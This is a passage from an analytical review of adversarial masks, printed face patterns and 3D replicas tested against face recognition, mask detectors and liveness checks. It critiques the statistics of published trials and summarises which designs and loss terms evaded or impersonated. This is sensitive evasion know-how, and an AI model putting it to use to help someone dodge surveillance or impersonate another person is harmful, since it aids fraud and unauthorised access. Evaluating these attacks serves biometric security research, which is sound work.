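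If the detector misses a face, the system has no face to compare or store. An adversarial mask that changes only the embedding still lets the system record an unidentified face, which a guard can look at and an operator can search again later with a different model.

The recognition rate in the corridor results counts only frames in which the detector, MTCNN, found a face. If MTCNN missed a wearer in 90 of 100 frames and the network recognised them in the other ten, the rate would be 100%. The rate therefore would not show whether a mask's pattern also disrupted detection. Reporting the number of detected frames for each mask would separate the effect on detection from the effect on recognition.

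### Trials by other teams and on newer systems

There seems to be no independent repeat of the corridor trial. The closest is a comparison in *Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization* (2023), which introduced SASMask. Ten people wore paper masks made with Zolfi and colleagues' method, and a known ArcFace model matched them to the target person in 76.75% of pictures, compared with 3% when they wore surgical masks. This supports the general approach but doesn't confirm the corridor figures, because the masks were newly computed and were used for impersonation instead of dodging.

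Kaznacheev and colleagues tested their forehead patch on ten people in 2025. Each participant walked towards a camera for 60 seconds indoors and again in daylight, turning their head by up to 15 degrees. The researchers added ten reference pictures of each participant to a large photo collection, either LFW or CelebA, and measured how often the system failed to pick the right person:

| Collection searched | Lighting | ArcFace | FaceNet |
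|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Indoors | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| LFW | Outdoors | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| CelebA | Indoors | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| CelebA | Outdoors | 71.6% | 99.4% |

The table has no rates for the same people without a patch or with a plain one, so FaceNet's high error rates are not clear evidence that the attack transfers. In the digital test, a piece of a stranger's forehead was usually enough to defeat FaceNet, so much of its failure on video may have little to do with the optimised pattern. The error rates also depend on the size of the collection. All four are higher with CelebA, which contains more people than LFW and so gives the system more chances to find a stranger who looks like a closer match than the participant.

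ArcFace still picked the right person in roughly 28% to 37% of frames. In the corridor, the system recognised people wearing the printed faces in a similar share of frames, yet it identified at least 25 of the 30 people. The two trials define recognition differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the forehead patch would often fail against a system that combines evidence from many frames. Kaznacheev and colleagues call their trial a proof of concept. They also say it was indoor only and that outdoor lighting remains to be tested, which doesn't match their own table.

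*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Zolfi and colleagues' method from *Adversarial Mask* on a commercial camera. Five volunteers, all enrolled in the camera's system, held a smartphone near their mouths with a computed patch on the screen. An attack succeeded if the camera reported anything other than the right identity. Patches made with Zolfi and colleagues' method succeeded in 28% of trials. Leonenkova and colleagues' own patches, computed on ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace together, succeeded in 48%, or 56% when the computation included a penalty for roughness. The camera still recognised the volunteers when the screen showed plain black, plain white or a random pattern.

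This experiment is a true black-box test of a product, and its 28% success rate is far below the corridor result. But a phone is flat and rigid, and covers much less of the face than a mask. Each patch was also tailored to one volunteer, so the test didn't cover universal patterns. The description of the experiment implies 125 trials per method, but every reported success rate is a multiple of 4%, which would fit 25 trials better. With 25 trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for the 28% rate is 12% to 49%. The results give reason to doubt that the corridor figures carry over to commercial cameras, but they don't show how well a fabric mask would work against such a camera.

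The smoother patches did slightly better against the camera, although Leonenkova and colleagues had expected the roughness penalty to be unnecessary on a screen, which can show fine detail that a printer would blur. With so few trials the difference may be chance, but there is no sign here that the smoothness a printed mask needs makes it less effective.

No published trial seems to have tested a universal printed mask on people against a transformer-based recognition model. The nearest evidence is the face-paint trial in *Adversarial Camouflage*, in which the paint had little effect on transformers. Several participants reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint, but these reports are anecdotal, and heavy paint of any design might have had the same effect. The researchers expect the patterns to work better when a system searches a very large database, because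 the correct person's score then has to beat those of many more strangers. Their trial did not include such a search, but the same reasoning would apply to a printed mask.

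## Tests of 3D masks on commercial services and devices, and reported cases

The corridor trial tested dodging, whereas the AT3D pieces are meant for impersonation and, on a phone or an access-control system, must also pass a liveness check. Yang and colleagues tested both impersonation and liveness on commercial products with 50 attacker-victim pairs. In their own comparison of eight attack methods, AT3D is the only one tested on both commercial recognition and commercial liveness checks. The next largest physical trial in that comparison is the corridor trial, with 30 people.

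For each pair, they photographed a volunteer with a fixed camera in natural light and computed a piece meant to make that volunteer pass as the victim. They then printed the piece and pasted it to the volunteer's face. They prioritized the outline covering the eyes and nose because it had done best in simulation. Each of the 50 results is for a pair, so the same volunteer may appear in several.

### Recognition services

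Three commercial services, from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, compared the volunteers with their victims. The paper conceals which service is which and reports the average similarity on a scale up to 100:

| Service | Bare face | With the printed piece |
|---|---|---|
| First | 22.2 | 82.5 |
| Second | 8.5 | 84.2 |
| Third | 24.1 | 74.9 |

These are large increases, but an average does not show how often an attack would succeed. If 40 of the 50 pairs score 90 and the other ten score 15, the average is 75, and 80% of the attacks succeed at a threshold of 70. If all 50 pairs score 75, the average is the same, but every attack succeeds at a threshold of 70 and none at 80. The results do not include the services' thresholds or the number of pairs that scored above them.

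The only control was the volunteers' bare faces, which the services did not already rate as similar to their victims' faces. The tests therefore don't show whether a plain printed copy of the victim's eyes and nose would have raised the scores as much.

A covering can also fail because the service finds no face. For *OODFace*, a benchmark of face recognition under unusual conditions, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew random ellipses over 5% to 25% of each photograph and submitted the results to three commercial services, including Tencent's. Averaged over the ellipse sizes, the services rejected 30% to 40% of these images and none of the clean ones. The high averages for AT3D suggest that its pieces rarely had this problem, perhaps because they look like part of a face.

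### Liveness services

The team also submitted pictures of the wearers to four commercial liveness services: FaceID, SenseID, Tencent and Aliyun. This FaceID is made by the company behind Face++ and is unrelated to Apple's Face ID. The tests focused on silent checks, which judge a face without asking the person to blink or turn their head.

The four services passed 46, 48, 41 and 48 of the 50 wearers (82% to 96%). The exact 95% confidence interval for the strictest service is 69% to 91%, so even that service would probably pass most wearers of such pieces.

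These services apparently received ordinary colour pictures, so they could not use depth or infrared data. Yang and colleagues show example images in which a flat patch stands out in depth and infrared while an AT3D piece does not. But they give no pass rates for flat prints or unoptimised 3D copies on the same four services, so the optimisation may contribute little to the high pass rates. A piece over the eyes and nose also leaves much of the wearer's skin visible, which may make the picture look more like a live face than a full mask would.

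To impersonate someone, a mask wearer must both pass the liveness check and match the victim's face. The results for the services don't show how many of the wearers who passed the check would also have matched their victims.

### Two phones and two access-control systems

The tests on complete devices do combine the two checks. Yang and colleagues used two phones with colour and depth cameras and two access-control systems that also had infrared cameras. They withheld the manufacturers' names and called the devices S-1 to S-4. The intervals in the table are again exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the reported counts:

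| Device and check | Accepted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-1, recognition alone | 33 of 50 | 66% | 51% to 79% |
| S-1, recognition and liveness | 23 of 50 | 46% | 32% to 61% |
| S-2, both | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| S-3, both | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| S-4, both | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |

S-1 is probably one of the access-control systems, because the team could load all the victims in a batch and read similarity scores, which phones don't normally allow. At the device's default threshold of 70, recognition alone would have let in 33 attackers. The liveness check stopped ten of them, or 30%, whereas the four online services rejected between 4% and 18% of the wearers. The device's extra sensors could explain the difference, but with only 33 cases, the gap between S-1 and the strictest online service may be due to chance.

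The batch import also suggests that S-1 built its templates from photographs. If so, its depth camera could help judge liveness but could not compare the shape of the wearer's face with the victim's. A device that enrols its owner with a depth camera and uses the depth data for matching could be harder to fool.

The other three devices were each tested on only ten pairs, because enrolling the victims one at a time took more work. Their intervals are too wide to show much about which device is more secure. S-3 accepted seven attackers and S-4 accepted three, but if both devices would accept exactly half of all such attackers in the long run, tests on ten pairs each would still differ by four or more about 12% of the time. The results do make it very unlikely that any of the three devices reliably stops these pieces, since even S-4's interval starts at 7%.

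The paper reports which pairs passed, but not how many tries they took. If a piece had an independent 20% chance of passing on each try, an attacker with five tries would get in 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A pass rate per pair could therefore be much higher than a pass rate per try, so the two are not comparable.

It is also hard to tell how much of a piece's effect survives printing. In simulation, the eyes-and-nose pieces computed on ArcFace impersonated the victim on one of the commercial services in 87% of cases. The physical tests give only an average score for that service, and the simulation did not include the four devices. The 66% for S-1 comes from a different system, so the difference of 21 percentage points does not measure the loss from printing.

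None of these figures is a good estimate for a mask over the lower face. The respirator-shaped pieces were tested only in simulations, where they did worse on the same commercial service (about 50%), and a liveness check may also respond to them differently. A respirator-shaped piece would probably do worse on S-1 than the 23 in 50 in the tests, but the published results aren't enough to calculate how much worse.

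The devices date from 2023 or earlier. Because their names are secret, outsiders can't repeat the tests or find out whether the manufacturers have since improved the devices.

### How well plain copies match

*A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019) used wax figures to measure how often copying a face is enough to fool recognition systems. Nobody can wear the figures, but they are about as faithful as copies of a face get. Three systems compared pictures of the figures with pictures of the real people. Depending on the set of pictures, OpenFace accepted 93% to 97% of the wax figure pictures, Face++ 93% to 96%, and the commercial software VeriLook 76% to 88%.

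The Face++ threshold was strict, set at an error rate of one in 100,000. This protects against strangers, because they rarely look alike, but much less against a good copy of someone's face, which can score nearly as high as another photograph of the same person.

Wearable masks have done less well in at least one comparable test. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* cites the earlier study of custom silicone masks of eight people on two commercial systems. In the worst case, at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, a system accepted 28% of the attacks. VeriLook accepted many more of the wax figures at the same false acceptance rate, so a looser threshold does not explain the difference. The masks were probably poorer likenesses, since a mask has to fit over another person's head and leaves that person's eyes visible. The recognition systems may also have differed.

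According to the same review, studies of printed photographs and screens show that systems that recognise genuine users more accurately also seem to accept more of these copies. This may be because a better system tolerates more variation in lighting and image quality, so a copy looks like one more variation. Improving recognition alone will therefore not stop replicas.

The masks in *UiAs*, the 2026 paper on wireless detection, matched research models far more often than the eight silicone masks matched the commercial systems:

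| System | Replica masks accepted |
|---|---|
| ArcFace | 95.6% |
| GhostFaceNet | 92.3% |
| AdaFace | 86.2% |
| FaceNet | 56.3% |
| Phones, manufacturer A | 63.3% |
| Phones, manufacturer B | 83.3% |
| Phones, manufacturer C | 36.7% |
| Tablets, manufacturer D | 73.3% |

The first four are recognition models without a liveness check. The phones and tablets have both a recognition model and a liveness check, and they rejected all the flat copies that the researchers tried. A 3D replica could still unlock current devices that reject flat pictures.

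The rates for the phones and tablets are less precise than they look. *UiAs* mentions three device models from each manufacturer and 30 attempts on each device, which would make 90 attempts per manufacturer. But all four rates are multiples of 1/30, which fits 30 attempts per manufacturer better. The researchers also describe only one customised silicone mask, modelled on a member of their team, and put the cost of such a mask at about $2,000. If most attempts used that mask, they repeatedly tested a single likeness. Someone whose face is harder to copy might have been much safer on the same phones.

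### Replicas made of different materials

Kang and colleagues had one person wear five masks. One was a photograph printed on paper. The other four were made from 3D scans, one in a sandstone material, one in paper pulp and two in silicone. The silicone masks were elastic and fitted the face more closely. A robotic arm moved the camera to film the wearer from set angles.

The researchers paired frames from these videos with both the person shown on the mask and the wearer. They counted a match with the person shown as correct and a match with the wearer as wrong. A model with high accuracy in this test therefore matches the mask to the person it shows and fails to recognise the wearer, which makes it vulnerable to impersonation.

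Kang and colleagues then degraded the frames with noise, blur, fog and other effects. They found that the changes in the masks' results depended on the material and differed from those for real faces. They suggest using this difference to detect masks.

The experiment used only five masks and one wearer, so it can't isolate the effect of material. The paper mask was a flat print, while the silicone masks had a 3D shape and fit better, so the differences may come from shape or fit rather than material. Isolating the effect of material would require several masks of the same person in each material, tested on several wearers.

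The 28 masks in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* came ready-made from an online seller. In the part of the test closest to normal use, 25 people wore them and filmed themselves with an iPhone 11 Pro, which gave 11,627 pictures. For comparison, 100 people without masks provided 3,760 pictures taken with the same phone.

The study then tested how well five published liveness methods, none of them trained on nylon masks, could tell the two groups apart. It reports each method's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of masks wrongly accepted equals the share of real faces wrongly rejected. From the best method to the worst, the average rates were 2.0%, 3.4%, 9.1%, 12.6% and 17.4%.

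Each average covers four versions of a method, trained on different combinations of public data. For the worst method, the standard deviation was 20.8 percentage points, larger than the average, so at least one version must have failed badly while others did well. An operator who chose this method because of one good test could get a very different result after retraining it.

Most of the detection methods caught most of the nylon masks, but the study did not test whether a recognition system would mistake the wearer for the person printed on the mask. The fabric stretches over the wearer's own facial structure, which could distort the likeness. The paper's claim that the masks are a serious threat to face recognition therefore needs a recognition test as well.

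The 2.0% also isn't directly comparable to the 82% to 96% of AT3D wearers who passed the commercial liveness services. A nylon mask covers the whole face with cloth, while an AT3D piece leaves part of the face bare. The liveness methods differed too, and each threshold in the nylon study could be chosen after the results were known, which isn't possible in a working system.

### What optimisation adds to a copy

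AT3D pieces got past the four devices in 30% to 70% of pairs, and the replicas in *UiAs* unlocked phones and tablets in 37% to 83% of attempts. These ranges are not directly comparable because the devices were different and years apart, one study counted pairs and the other attempts, and the replicas covered the whole face. Their overlap therefore doesn't show that optimisation adds nothing.

None of these studies compares an optimised piece with an unoptimised copy of the same victim on the same wearer. Yang and colleagues could have done so by also printing the piece each search started from. The closest evidence is still the digital comparison by Xiao and colleagues, in which plain copying accounted for more than half of the best result.

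Optimisation can do little to help a full-face mask pass the recognition step, because ArcFace already matched the replicas in *UiAs* in 96% of cases. The liveness check may have stopped some of them on the phones. A pattern computed only to raise the similarity score does not help a mask pass that check, and could make the mask more likely to fail if it looked less like skin.

A piece that covers only the eyes and nose leaves the wearer's mouth, chin and cheeks visible, and these pull the embedding back towards the wearer's own. A faithful copy of the target's eyes and nose may not outweigh them, but an exaggerated one might. If optimisation helps impersonation in practice, it is probably by letting a small piece replace a full mask.

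Testing this directly would require more than ten pairs. If each wearer tried both pieces on one device, only the pairs in which one piece succeeded and the other failed would show a difference. With ten pairs, the optimised piece would need at least six wins and no losses, or at least eight wins and one loss, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 50 pairs, 12 wins and three losses would be enough.

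### Company demonstrations

Two widely reported demonstrations came from companies. In November 2017, shortly after the iPhone X went on sale, the Vietnamese security company Bkav showed a mask unlocking one. In December 2019, Kneron, an American company that develops face recognition technology, said its masks had passed face recognition at Alipay and WeChat payment terminals.

Both demonstrations tested machines, so they are more direct evidence about face recognition than most fraud cases. But a successful demonstration proves only that an attack can work at least once. A mask that succeeds in 5% of independent tries has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the result because they sold security or recognition products.

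The owner's cooperation can make such a demonstration easier than a real attack. Some phones update the stored template when someone enters the correct passcode after a failed face match. A tester who knows the passcode could therefore cause the phone to accept the mask, even by accident. The same concern applies to academic tests on phones unless the researchers re-enrol the owner and never enter the passcode between attempts.

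The masks in both demonstrations imitated real people. They therefore belong with the replica studies and say nothing about computed patterns.

### Frauds that deceived people

*UiAs* mentions two crimes as evidence of the threat from realistic masks. In 2010, a bank robber in the United States wore one, and the police arrested an innocent man. In the other, a fraudster wore a mask of the French defence minister and obtained tens of millions of euros. *UiAs* describes each crime in only part of a sentence and relies on other publications for the details.

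The robber's mask misled the people who tried to identify him afterwards, and the false minister had to convince the people he asked for money. Neither account involves a face recognition system that accepted the mask. The wrongful arrest doesn't prove that the mask was a good copy of the arrested man, because witnesses also confuse strangers who look similar.

Different masks can fool people and machines. Someone on a video call may accept a stiff or blurred face because the story is convincing and the connection seems poor. The story has no effect on a phone, which can measure depth and compare the face with a template. An AT3D piece might pass a camera but look strange to a guard at the same door. The two frauds are good evidence that realistic masks can support a crime, but poor evidence about the error rates of phones or access-control systems.

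*UiAs* also cites reports of mask attacks on mobile banking, remote identity checks, access control and border inspection, but doesn't describe what happened. Such a report would count as evidence against a recognition system only if it showed that the system accepted the mask without a human making the decision, and stated whether a liveness check was in use.

Neither the two company demonstrations nor the two crimes involved a pattern optimised against a recognition model. Criminals have reason to prefer a replica, since it can deceive people as well as machines and requires no knowledge of the system. But many uses of an optimised mask would also be missing from the known cases. The victim of an impersonation may notice a missing payment or an unexplained entry, but when a dodging mask works, the system records an unknown face, and the operator has no particular reason to suspect the pattern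 on the mask.

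## Measurements of how conspicuous a mask is and what concealment costs

A dodging mask avoids suspicion only if the people around the wearer don't find it odd. *Face De-Identification* lists legality, suspicion and attention as social factors that decide whether anyone can use a worn attack, whatever its success rate. Researchers have tried several ways to make masks less conspicuous, but few have asked people to look at the results.

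A mask can be inconspicuous in three senses. Bystanders may see it without finding it unusual. An image measure, a formula that compares two pictures, may score it as similar to an ordinary mask. Or software, such as a detector that flags masked faces, may fail to detect it.

A mask can meet one of these standards and fail another. In *Masked Faces with Faced Masks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a detector flagged 91% of plain medical masks, which few passers-by would have noticed during the pandemic. It missed 72% of masks printed with the lower half of a face, but anyone talking to the wearer would see that the printed mouth doesn't move.

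How much concealment an attacker needs depends on how the mask is used. Someone unlocking a stolen phone may be alone, while someone avoiding the cameras in a railway station walks past hundreds of people. If each passer-by had an independent 1% chance of noticing the mask, the chance that at least one of 100 passers-by would notice it is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Structural similarity

The most common image measure in this work is structural similarity, or SSIM. For two pictures a and b, it is

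SSIM = [(2μ_a μ_b + C₁)(2σ_ab + C₂)] / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)]

Here μ is a picture's average brightness and σ² its variance, a measure of contrast. The covariance σ_ab measures how closely the light and dark areas of the two pictures match. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the formula stable when the other terms are near zero. Identical pictures score 1. Programs usually calculate SSIM in many small windows and average the results.

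Suppose a flowered mask has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. With constants of 0.0001 and 0.0009, a copy with the same flowers but an average brightness of 0.6 scores 0.98. If the copy instead has the original brightness but its flowers are in different places, so that its light and dark areas no longer line up with the original's and the covariance is zero, the score drops to 0.04. A bystander would still see two masks of the same kind.

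The average score can also be high when a change is conspicuous. If someone printed a staring eye over 5% of the picture, and the score fell to 0 there but stayed at 1 elsewhere, the average would still be 0.95, even though people would notice the eye at once.

SSIM also needs a reference picture that matches the altered one except for the alteration. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, decided against such measures because an exact reference is hard to get in a changing environment. Bystanders have no reference picture either, and they judge a mask by what they are used to seeing people wear.

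### An attack hidden in a decorative style

SASMask, the method from *Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization*, hides the attack in a decorative pattern. It relies on style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one picture with the colours and textures of another. The researchers first trained a network to draw decorative masks with no attack in them. They then trained it further, so that its masks would also make a recognition model accept the wearer as a chosen person. This second stage minimises

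L = L_FR + 100 × L₁ + 10 × TV + 0.001 × L_c + 1000 × L_s

L_FR falls as the masked face becomes more similar to the target in the recognition model's embedding. The other four terms are meant to make the mask less conspicuous. L₁ is the pixel difference from the decorative mask without an attack, and TV is a roughness penalty like the one in *Adversarial Mask*. L_c measures how far the result departs from the content of the original pattern, and L_s measures how far it departs from the decorative style. The terms differ greatly in size before weighting, so the weights don't show their relative importance.

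The style term compares how often visual features occur together, regardless of where they occur. Moving a group of red dots from the left cheek to the right, for example, hardly changes the term. The program can therefore rearrange the decoration to suit the attack, within the limits that the pixel and content terms set.

Some decorations suit a given target better than others. The program therefore gives each candidate style a weight, adjusts the weights during training, and keeps the style with the largest weight. The formula doesn't favour decorations that people commonly wear, so the chosen style could look unusual.

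The researchers compared SASMask with masks made by Zolfi and colleagues' method, adapted for impersonation. They tested both on 1,000 photographs for each of four targets, against the ArcFace model they had used to compute the masks:

| Target | SASMask: success | SASMask: SSIM | Adversarial Mask: success | Adversarial Mask: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivica Fox | 98.8% | 0.913 | 98.6% | 0.661 |
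| Aaron Eckhart | 91.7% | 0.884 | 89.3% | 0.768 |
| Patricia Hearst | 85.3% | 0.912 | 81.7% | 0.593 |
| Steve Park | 84.4% | 0.918 | 78.5% | 0.608 |

SASMask had a higher success rate and higher structural similarity (SSIM) than *Adversarial Mask* for every target. With 50 targets, SASMask succeeded in 89.8% of cases at an SSIM of 0.917, compared with 69.8% at 0.667 for *Adversarial Mask*.

The reference for these SSIM scores is the decorative mask without the attack. SASMask's training keeps the result close to that mask, while *Adversarial Mask* only penalises roughness and may end up far from its starting pattern. A large gap in SSIM was therefore to be expected, and it doesn't show which mask would look stranger to someone who had never seen the reference. A mask with a high SSIM score can still be conspicuous if the decoration itself is garish.

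The comparison also covers the whole face picture, and the part above the mask is the same in both versions. The mask takes up at most 54% of the picture. If the scores are averages over small windows, an overall score of 0.913 corresponds to about 0.84 within the mask area, and 0.661 to about 0.37.

Other scores from the same experiment show that SSIM is a poor measure of what a person would notice. Masks with random changes scored 0.717 for Vivica Fox, higher than *Adversarial Mask*. An attack that could change each colour value by up to half its full range scored 0.855, although changes of that size can be plainly visible.

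### A sudden loss of success

SASMask's higher success rate may not come from concealment, because the method also draws masks differently and offers a choice of styles. An experiment that removed the concealment terms gives a better idea of their effect on success. For Vivica Fox, removing them raised the success rate only from 98.8% to 99.7%, while SSIM fell from 0.913 to 0.626.

The cost rose abruptly when the researchers increased the weights further:

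| Setting | Success | SSIM | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.913 | 1.901 |
| Pixel-difference weight 10 instead of 100 | 99.1% | 0.873 | 1.864 |
| Pixel-difference weight 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.0% | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| Smoothness weight 1 instead of 10 | 98.8% | 0.907 | 1.895 |
| Smoothness weight 100 instead of 10 | 0.0% | 0.922 | 0.922 |

A heavier weight on the roughness term can end an attack altogether. Suppose a working attack lowers L_FR by 1 but raises the roughness term by 0.03. At a weight of 10, the extra roughness adds 0.3 to the total, so the attack still lowers the total overall. At a weight of 100, it adds 3, and the program reaches a lower total without the attack.

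The real decline may be more gradual than the table suggests. The success rate counts only pictures that pass the match threshold, so similarity to the target could fall steadily for a while before the rate drops. The researchers also changed the weights by factors of ten, so a smoothness weight of 20 or 50 might still have worked. These results are for Vivica Fox, the easiest of the four targets, and a harder target probably leaves less room for concealment.

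The two masks that had no effect scored only 0.009 and 0.014 higher on SSIM than the working mask, which was therefore almost as similar to its reference as they were. Near that level, SSIM is a poor indicator of whether a mask contains a working attack.

The last column is the paper's summary score, which adds the success rate to SSIM. An unaltered decorative mask would score about 1, because its SSIM is 1 and it almost never impersonates anyone. A mask that always worked but had an SSIM of 0 would also score 1. A useless mask can therefore score about the same as one that may be usable by an attacker who is alone with a device.

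Adding the two numbers also treats one percentage point of success as worth 0.01 of SSIM, and no observations of people support that weighting. Even so, the standard setting ranks first among the nine reported settings unless SSIM counts more than about seven times as much as success, or success more than about nine times as much as SSIM. The score is adequate for tuning this program but not for ranking masks by how dangerous they are.

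Making a mask less conspicuous does not necessarily weaken its transfer to other models. In tests on models that had not been used to compute the masks, SASMask had a higher average success rate than *Adversarial Mask* in nine of ten comparisons. Xiao and colleagues had earlier found that flat patches transferred best with a moderate limit on how much each pixel could change. An attacker may therefore lose little transfer by restraining a pattern, unless the restraint is so strong that the attack fails.

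### SASMask on paper and on commercial services

In SASMask's physical test, the ten people who wore paper versions of *Adversarial Mask* also wore SASMask prints and decorative masks without an attack. The researchers filmed a short video of each person in each mask and took ten frames from it, three from the left, three from the right and four from the front. They then measured how often the known ArcFace model accepted the wearer as the target:

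| Worn | Accepted as the target |
|---|---|
| No mask | 1.00% |
| Surgical mask | 3.00% |
| Decorative masks without an attack | 7.25% |
| Adversarial Mask | 76.75% |
| SASMask | 85.25% |

The decorative masks are a useful control because they show that a busy pattern alone rarely leads to impersonation. The lead of 8.5 percentage points over *Adversarial Mask* is less certain because each figure is based on 400 pictures of only ten people.

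The trial tested whether the attack still worked after printing, but not whether the printed masks were still inconspicuous. Nobody rated how the wearers looked, and the SSIM scores come from digital images, which lack the creases and colour shifts of a paper mask.

The tests on commercial services also used digital pictures, with attacks added to photographs from the LFW collection. The services returned these average similarity scores:

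| Service | Unaltered face | Adversarial Mask | SASMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 9.4 | 31.8 | 33.9 |
| iFLYTEK | 49.3 | 87.4 | 85.9 |
| Tencent | 11.0 | 35.2 | 38.2 |

Both attacks raised the scores on all three services by similar amounts, so SASMask's closer resemblance to a decorative mask did not make it noticeably weaker. The services' scales evidently differ, since iFLYTEK gave nearly 50 points to unaltered pictures of different people. The paper gives no match thresholds, so the results don't show how many of the pictures any service would have accepted.

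### Masks that imitate a bare face

Zhu and colleagues tried to make a mask that software would classify as an unmasked face. Shops already sold masks printed with the lower halves of celebrities' faces, and the researchers simulated such masks on photographs. Their program uses a recognition model to find the face most like the wearer's among 3,136 computer-generated faces. It then divides both faces into matching triangles between landmark points, stretches the generated face's triangles to fit the wearer's, and pastes in the part from the nose down.

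To turn this plain face print into an attack, the program changes it so as to maximise

D(f(masked face), f(bare face)) − J(mask detector's output, "no mask")

D is the distance between the two embeddings, so a larger value means the wearer is harder to recognise. J is the detector's error when the desired answer is "no mask", so a smaller value means the mask is harder to detect. One version of the attack adds noise of up to 0.04 to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other adds noise of up to 0.01 and then applies a filter that replaces each pixel with a mixture of the pixels in a 5-by-5 square around it. The program optimises the proportions of each mixture.

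The researchers tested the designs on 3,530 photographs of 80 celebrities. The recognition model had to find another photograph of the same person in a collection of a million pictures, which it did in 98% of cases without a mask. The known model was a 50-layer ArcFace network, and the unfamiliar one a 50-layer CosFace network:

| Design | Identified by known model | Identified by unfamiliar model | Detected as a mask |
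|---|---|---|---|
| Plain medical mask | 73.9% | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Plain face print | 51.5% | 64.0% | 27.7% |
| Face print with noise | 0.001% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Face print with noise and filter | 0.001% | 6.7% | 7.0% |

An ordinary face print, without any optimisation, lowered mask detection by 63 percentage points, and optimisation lowered it by about another 21. Recognition by the known model fell by 22 points with the ordinary print and by another 51 with optimisation. An attacker who only wants to get past a mask detector could therefore achieve most of the effect with an ordinary print.

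The 51% might have been lower with a different print. Zhu and colleagues chose the most similar generated face to make the result look natural, but a lookalike's mouth and chin probably also make the wearer easier to recognise. The procedure tailors each print to one photograph, so these results don't apply to a universal pattern.

The experiment tested transfer to an unfamiliar model, CosFace, only for recognition. It used just one mask detector, and the program had access to it. According to Zhu and colleagues, developers had trained such detectors on masks in solid colours. The 7% detection rate therefore shows what an attacker can do against one known detector of that period.

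In this experiment, making a mask look like a bare face also helped it defeat recognition. Noise of the same maximum strength on a plain medical mask could lower identification by the known model to 0.4%, but the unfamiliar model still identified the wearer in 67% of cases, compared with only 7% when the noise was added over a face print. The medical masks with noise were also much easier to detect, at rates between 39% and 66% depending on the attack.

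Zhu and colleagues used SSIM and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) to measure how natural the optimised prints looked. PSNR converts the average squared difference between two pictures into decibels. Higher values on either measure mean smaller changes. The noise version had an SSIM of 0.9808 and a PSNR of 38.76 decibels, and the filtered version had 0.9812 and 40.45 decibels. On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, these PSNR values correspond to typical changes of about 2.9 and 2.4 levels, averaged over the whole picture. This small difference is weak support for a claim that one version looks more natural.

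The SSIM of 0.98 compares the optimised print with the plain face print, so it shows that the optimisation changed the print very little. It does not measure whether the print passes for a real mouth and chin, and so does not show that these masks are less conspicuous than SASMask, whose SSIM is 0.913.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their two versions in a better way than by adding success to similarity. They varied the strength of each attack and compared PSNR at equal levels of recognition accuracy. The filtered version changed the pictures less at every level. This method avoids having to decide how much similarity to trade for success, although PSNR is no better than SSIM at predicting what a bystander would notice.

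### Printed faces without wearers

Pandemic restrictions kept Zhu and colleagues from recruiting people to wear the masks, so they printed 20 altered face pictures on an office printer and photographed the prints. They cut the mask area out of each photograph and pasted it digitally onto the original face. This reproduces the colour changes from printing and photographing, but not the fabric, folds and straps of a real mask or the raised edge where it meets the skin.

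| Design after printing | Identified by known model | Identified by unfamiliar model | Detected as a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain medical mask | 73.0% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Plain face print | 55.7% | 75.3% | 10% |
| Face print with noise | 0% | 21.9% | 10% |
| Face print with noise and filter | 0% | 16.9% | 10% |

The optimisation still had a large effect on recognition, but the mask detector flagged two of 20 pictures for each kind of face print, optimised or not. The exact 95% confidence interval for two in 20 runs from 1% to 32%, which includes both the 28% and the 7% from the digital test. These pictures therefore provide no evidence that the optimisation helps a printed mask against a mask detector.

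Both software and people would probably notice a worn print more easily. Its edge casts a shadow, and the printed lips stay still when the wearer speaks. These signs may disappear from a distance or in a blurred picture. Zhu and colleagues did not ask any observers whether the faces looked bare.

### What people say when researchers ask them

Li and colleagues surveyed 48 physical attacks on all kinds of vision systems. Designers claimed that 20 of the attacks looked natural or stealthy, but they ran no experiment to support the claim for 11 of those, and they asked people about only five.

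Li and colleagues showed 126 people pictures of simulated vehicles, some with an adversarial pattern on the bodywork, for 2.5 seconds each and asked them to rate each picture's naturalness from 1 to 5. Unaltered vehicles averaged 3.93, while the highest-rated of the five attacks averaged only 2.77. Vehicles with harmless decorative paint averaged about 2.85, so any unusual decoration would produce most of the drop. A rating study of masks therefore needs ordinary decorated masks as a control, because an adversarial mask compared only with a plain blue one could get a low rating simply for having a pattern.

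Attacks also looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and the right viewing conditions raised a rating by up to 35%. One pattern looked more natural than another overall but less natural at 10 metres. A photograph taken from one position is therefore not enough to determine which of two masks is less conspicuous.

The raters judged vehicles on a screen, and most were young people from a university campus. People may be much more sensitive to oddities in a face than in a car's paintwork. The numbers don't apply to masks, but the same sources of error probably affect ratings of masks too.

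NatMask is one of the few adversarial masks that people have rated. VIPL (2025), a computer vision group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced it in January 2025. NatMask reconstructs the wearer's face in 3D and draws the mask on it with a differentiable renderer. A step called identity-aware style injection is meant to help the pattern work against unfamiliar face recognition models. The method can be used for both dodging and impersonation.

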